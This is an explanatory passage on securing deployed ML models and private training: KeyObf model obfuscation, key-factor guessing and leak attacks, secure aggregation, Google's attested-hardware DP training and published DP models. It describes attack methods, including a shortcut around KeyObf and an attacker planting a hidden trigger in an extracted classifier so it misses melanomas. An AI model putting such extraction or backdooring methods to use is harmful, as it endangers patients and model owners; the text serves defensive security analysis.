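If α is 0.25, the recovery factor is 4. The owner might choose a key factor of 20 and store 0.2 in the app. An app with the key factor multiplies by 0.2 and then by 20, which is the same as multiplying by 4. Without the key factor, the numbers leaving that step are 20 times too small. The model has ten such steps in the main experiments.

The owner gives users the key factors as follows.

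1. The owner creates a secret master key and computes all the key factors from it.
2. The owner builds one version of the app, containing the stored factors, for all users.
3. For each user, the owner computes a different user key and encrypts the list of key factors with it. The encrypted list is part of a file called the user's credential.
4. The user's app decrypts the credential and applies the factors. If the user key or the credential is wrong, decryption fails and the app refuses to run the model.

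The owner can therefore add a user without changing the app. The threat model includes an attacker who has the app but no key and may disable the credential check. Licensed users may study the app out of curiosity or for profit, but Song, Wang and colleagues assume these users do not share their keys or credentials.

The researchers compared KeyObf with unprotected models, ModelObfuscator, DynaMO and a version of KeyObf without the split factors. The running times are averages over six image classifiers. The extraction column gives the share of weights recovered by DLModelExplorer, the program that defeated ModelObfuscator.

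| Method | No credential | Credential check disabled | Weights extracted | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Model works | No check to disable | 100% | 209 ms |
| ModelObfuscator | Model works | No check to disable | 97.76% | 335 ms |
| DynaMO | Model works | No check to disable | 51.6% | 388 ms |
| KeyObf without split factors | App refuses | Model works | 48.9% | 390 ms |
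| KeyObf | App refuses | Output is invalid | 48.9% | 391 ms |

Splitting the factors stopped the model from working after the attacker had disabled the check. This is a useful second layer because an attacker can remove a check that runs on their own phone. Splitting did not hide the weights, since the program extracted 48.9% with or without it.

The split itself added almost no time, but KeyObf as a whole made the models 88% slower. In the same tests, DynaMO made them 86% slower and ModelObfuscator 61%. Zhou, Grundy and colleagues measured a slowdown of only about 1% for ModelObfuscator, and DynaMO's designers reported a similar figure for their system. The models and hardware were different, so the hospitals would need to time the app on the phones their doctors use.

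### Guessing the key factors

An attacker without a key can try to guess the factors. Song, Wang and colleagues gave a search program the possible range of the factors, 100 labelled images and up to 2,000 guesses. After each guess, the program measured the model's error on the images and used the result to choose the next guess. A trial succeeded if the model regained at least 90% of its original accuracy, which was 72.6%.

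| Number of key factors | Successful trials | Average accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% |
| 22 | 1 of 3 | 63.9% |
| 44 | 0 of 3 | 52.6% |
| 88 | 0 of 3 | 7.2% |
| 176 | 0 of 3 | 1.6% |
| 352 | 0 of 3 | 1.9% |

The split gave hardly any protection with ten factors, one for each step. With 352 factors, one for each channel (one of the many separate signals that a layer passes on), the model did little better than guessing among the 100 classes. The result for 44 factors is less reassuring than "0 of 3" makes it look, because a model with 52.6% accuracy could give an attacker a good starting point for further training.

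The researchers chose the limit of 2,000 guesses, and nothing enforces it on an attacker's own computer. An attacker who has reverse-engineered the app could also compute gradients, which show how to adjust all 352 factors at once, but the experiment did not include such an attack.

There also seems to be a shortcut. All the channels at one step share the same α, so the stored factor and the key factor multiply to the same number for every channel there. After a non-linear step, KeyObf inserts a separate layer that only does this multiplication. An attacker who found that layer could ignore the stored factors and multiply every channel by a single guess at 1/α. That would leave ten unknown numbers instead of 352, and the search succeeded every time with ten. However, finding these layers in compiled code might take considerable work.

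### One disloyal doctor

A disloyal user is probably a greater danger than guessing. Each doctor has a different user key, but every credential contains the same key factors. If one doctor sells the decrypted key factors, or malware copies them from one phone's memory, they work with every copy of the app. Whoever obtains them can multiply the stored and key factors together and build a version of the classifier that needs no credential.

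Song, Wang and colleagues exclude this by assumption. The assumption becomes harder to accept as the number of users grows. If each of 1,000 doctors independently had a 0.1% chance of leaking the list in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

Closing the doctor's account would not repair the damage. The hospitals would have to choose new factors and send everyone a new app and credential, and the old version would still work for anyone with the leaked list. The researchers leave cancelling keys to future work. Giving each doctor a different list might show who had leaked it, but the hospitals would need to build a separate app for each doctor, and the leaked copy would still run.

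KeyObf also does not protect patients' privacy. A licensed doctor can run membership inference offline without a query limit, and only protection built in during training would limit what the attack reveals. The hospitals could train with DP and then apply KeyObf without weakening the DP guarantee, because KeyObf uses only the finished weights.

In a different attack, someone replaces the classifier instead of copying it. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who takes the model out of a traffic-sign app, adds a hidden response to a particular sticker, and puts the altered model back. Someone could do the same to the hospitals' classifier so that it misses melanomas next to a blue dot. KeyObf compares the app's files with a digital fingerprint in the credential, but this check runs on the user's device and does not guarantee that the files are unaltered. Doctors would be safer if they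 could install the app only from a source that the hospitals control.

### Training across phones with secure aggregation

In the two designs so far, someone collects the training data in one place. A phone company that wants to learn from what people type may prefer not to hold the text. The threat model then has to include the company that runs the server, which might look at individual contributions, as well as fake participants and anyone who later obtains the finished model.

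In the older form of federated learning, each phone computes a change to the model from its own data and sends only that change, called an update. Updates can still reveal what someone typed, so phones can hide them with secure aggregation. Suppose three phones hold the values 4, 7 and 2, and only the total should be revealed. Each pair of phones shares a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. The phones might then send 34, −13 and −8. None of these is informative alone, but the random numbers cancel out when they are added together, giving the correct total of 13.

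The total needs protection too, because a server that runs fake phones can subtract their known contributions from it to isolate the one real participant's update. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, say that this danger has led some designers to add distributed DP, in which every phone contributes a little noise. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) likewise describes adding noise to updates before they reach the server.

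The two layers depend on each other. If n phones contribute equal shares of noise, each share has a standard deviation 1/√n of the total's, or about 1/81 with 6,500 phones. If secure aggregation fails, the server sees each update with only that small amount of noise and can probably learn a good deal from it. The finished model still contains all the noise, so it keeps its guarantee against outsiders. If instead the other 6,499 phones are fake and leave out their noise, the remaining person is no better protected from the server than if secure aggregation had failed.

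A few hospitals could protect themselves more easily than thousands of phones could. If ten hospitals train together, each could add enough noise to protect its own patients without relying on the others. The total noise would then be √10, or about 3.2, times what they would need if everyone were honest.

### Training inside attested hardware

Google has moved some of this work to trusted execution environments (TEEs), the isolated hardware described earlier. These TEEs are on Google's own servers and have to protect secrets from Google itself. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google uses them to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard.

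1. A phone checks a public log for two entries: the software of a key service, which itself runs in TEEs, and an access policy that contains the exact training program.
2. The phone encrypts its training data, attaches the policy and uploads both.
3. The key service releases a decryption key only to TEEs that prove they are running the software named in the policy. This proof is called attestation, and it relies on a signature from the hardware.
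4. The program trains the model with DP inside the TEEs and releases only the noisy results.

Outside experts can read the program in the public log and check how it adds noise. Under the old system, phone owners could inspect the software on their phones with some effort, but could not verify what the server did.

The new system also needs less noise for the same privacy. Under the old one, the server had to use whichever phones were charging and connected to Wi-Fi. In 38 days of training a Japanese model, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed, and some contributed much more often than others. With the data already uploaded, the program can use every phone's data once before using any of it again. An English model needed 5,000 rounds of 6,500 phones, or 32.5 million contributions. Spread evenly over 11.8 million uploads, that is at most three per phone, compared with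 up to eight under the old system. For the same privacy budget, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of 9.54.

Daly and colleagues state the privacy budget in a unit called zCDP, written ρ, instead of as ε. A smaller ρ means more privacy, and the standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)).

The best new English model had ρ = 0.215, and the production model it competed with had ρ = 0.641. With δ = 10⁻⁸, these correspond to an ε of about 4.2 and 7.5. The actual limits on membership inference are tighter than those figures suggest. Because the guarantee comes from normally distributed noise and does not rely on random sampling, the formula used earlier for privacy audits applies with μ = √(2ρ). An attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate could identify at most 4.7% of the phones that contributed to the new model, and 12% of those that contributed to the production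 model.

In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed as quickly with the new model as with the old one and corrected its suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months. So far Google has trained only models of up to ten million weights this way, far fewer than a modern language model has.

### When the hardware or the program fails

Attested hardware changes what an attacker gains from each failure.

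| What fails | Secure aggregation with noise from every phone | Google's TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy during training | The server sees updates with very little noise | An attacker can read the raw training data |
| The noise | The server sees only totals, with no proven limit on what they reveal | Raw data stays hidden, with no proven limit on what the model reveals |
| Many participants are fake | The real participants lose most of the noise | The DP limit holds, because the program adds all the noise itself |
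| Someone steals the finished model | The DP limit holds | The DP limit holds |

The main drawback of the new design, shown in the first row, is that phones now send the raw training data instead of updates. Encryption keys expire after a set time (30 days in one of Google's examples), which limits how much an attacker could decrypt, but outsiders cannot verify that Google enforces the expiry. Cheu and colleagues, who describe a related Google system for collecting statistics, assume that the company running it and the chipmaker do not conspire. They add that the system does not yet prevent leaks through side channels such as timing and patterns of memory use.

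Attestation proves which program ran, but somebody still has to read that program to check that it is private. An example program in Daly and colleagues' appendix protects a running total by adding a random whole number between −10 and 10. If one person's data raises the total by 1, there is a 1 in 21 chance that the published number could not have occurred without that person's data. Anyone who knew the rest of the data would then be certain that the person's data was included. The program is only meant to show programmers how to use the system, but a TEE would run it as faithfully as a properly private one.

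Less obvious mistakes are possible in the steps around the noise. Cheu and colleagues give an example from their statistics system, which limits how many categories one upload may contribute to. It sets the limit near the 83rd percentile of categories per upload. Suppose Alice's upload belongs either to "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker adds 82 fake uploads that belong to one category and 17 that belong to two. Alice's upload is now the 83rd of 100, so the percentile is 2 if she is in the embarrassing category and 1 if she is not. Hiding the percentile would not be enough, because the system adds noise in proportion to it and the attacker could estimate the amount of noise. Google therefore computes the percentile with DP.

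The operator might also try to reduce the noise by restarting the program. Repeating the same training round 100 times and averaging the results would cut the noise to a tenth. The key service prevents this by recording the last release. If a program publishes a model after round 200 and crashes during round 206, it can resume from a point saved in rounds 200 to 205 but not from an earlier one.

The unit of privacy also needs checking. In the statistics system, the unit is a single upload, so someone who uploads every week has a weaker guarantee than the stated ε suggests. Cheu and colleagues plan to let developers define the unit as, for example, everything one user contributes in a week.

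Apple also uses DP to learn from people's phones, but mostly to measure trends. In *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*, Apple says it combines DP with synthetic data (artificial examples) to improve features such as email summaries for users who opt in to sharing device analytics. According to MacStories, Apple first used DP in this way for Genmoji, which creates custom emoji, and planned to extend it to other image and writing tools.

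Apple says that these methods reveal overall trends without revealing anything about an individual. That claim can be only as strong as ε, δ and the limit on how often one person contributes allow. If a server adds the noise instead of each phone, the answers need another layer of protection until the server has added it. Asking users to opt in does not reduce what a breach reveals about those who agree.

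### Published weights

Finally, suppose the hospitals publish the classifier so that any clinic in the world can use it. The attacker can now be anyone, with unlimited queries, full access to gradients, and years to invent better attacks. Logins, query limits and hidden scores have no effect, and disguising the file is pointless because the hospitals want people to use it. Only what the hospitals did before and during training still protects patients.

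Google's VaultGemma is the best-known language model published on these terms. Google proved a DP limit of ε ≤ 2 for each training sequence and also tested whether the model would reproduce its training text. *VaultGemma* reports that the tests detected no exact or approximate memorisation. The proof is weaker for text that appeared in many sequences, and such tests can partly make up for this, but they show only that one kind of attack failed.

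If the DP layer of a published model fails, nothing is left behind it, and the hospitals cannot recall the file. The other layers therefore have to come before release:

- The hospitals can leave out photographs that the classifier does not need. A photograph that they never used cannot leak from the weights, whatever happens to the noise.
- They can remove duplicates and treat each patient as the unit of privacy.
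- They can ask outside experts to check the code, and audit trial versions with planted records before training the final one.
- They can delete the intermediate weights, which would make some attacks stronger.

Publishing also requires the hospitals to plan their privacy budget in advance, because old versions remain available when new ones come out. If they want a total of ε = 1 over five yearly releases trained on the same patients, simple addition allows only 0.2 for each, which could greatly reduce accuracy. They could instead train each version only on new patients, starting from the previous published weights. Each patient's record would then count towards one release, and every release could use ε = 1. This would work only if the hospitals could reliably tell when a new photograph came from a former patient.

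A patient may later ask the hospitals to remove their photographs. The hospitals can delete the files and train a new classifier, but they cannot remove the patient's influence from copies of the old one that people have already downloaded. With DP at ε = 1, that influence was small from the start, but this may not satisfy the patient or the law.

Differential privacy does not stop a fraudster from using the published weights to design adversarial examples. Adversarial training before release could make this harder. The hospitals could not rely on randomised smoothing, because clinics that downloaded the file would have to apply it each time they ran the classifier, and the hospitals could not make them do so.
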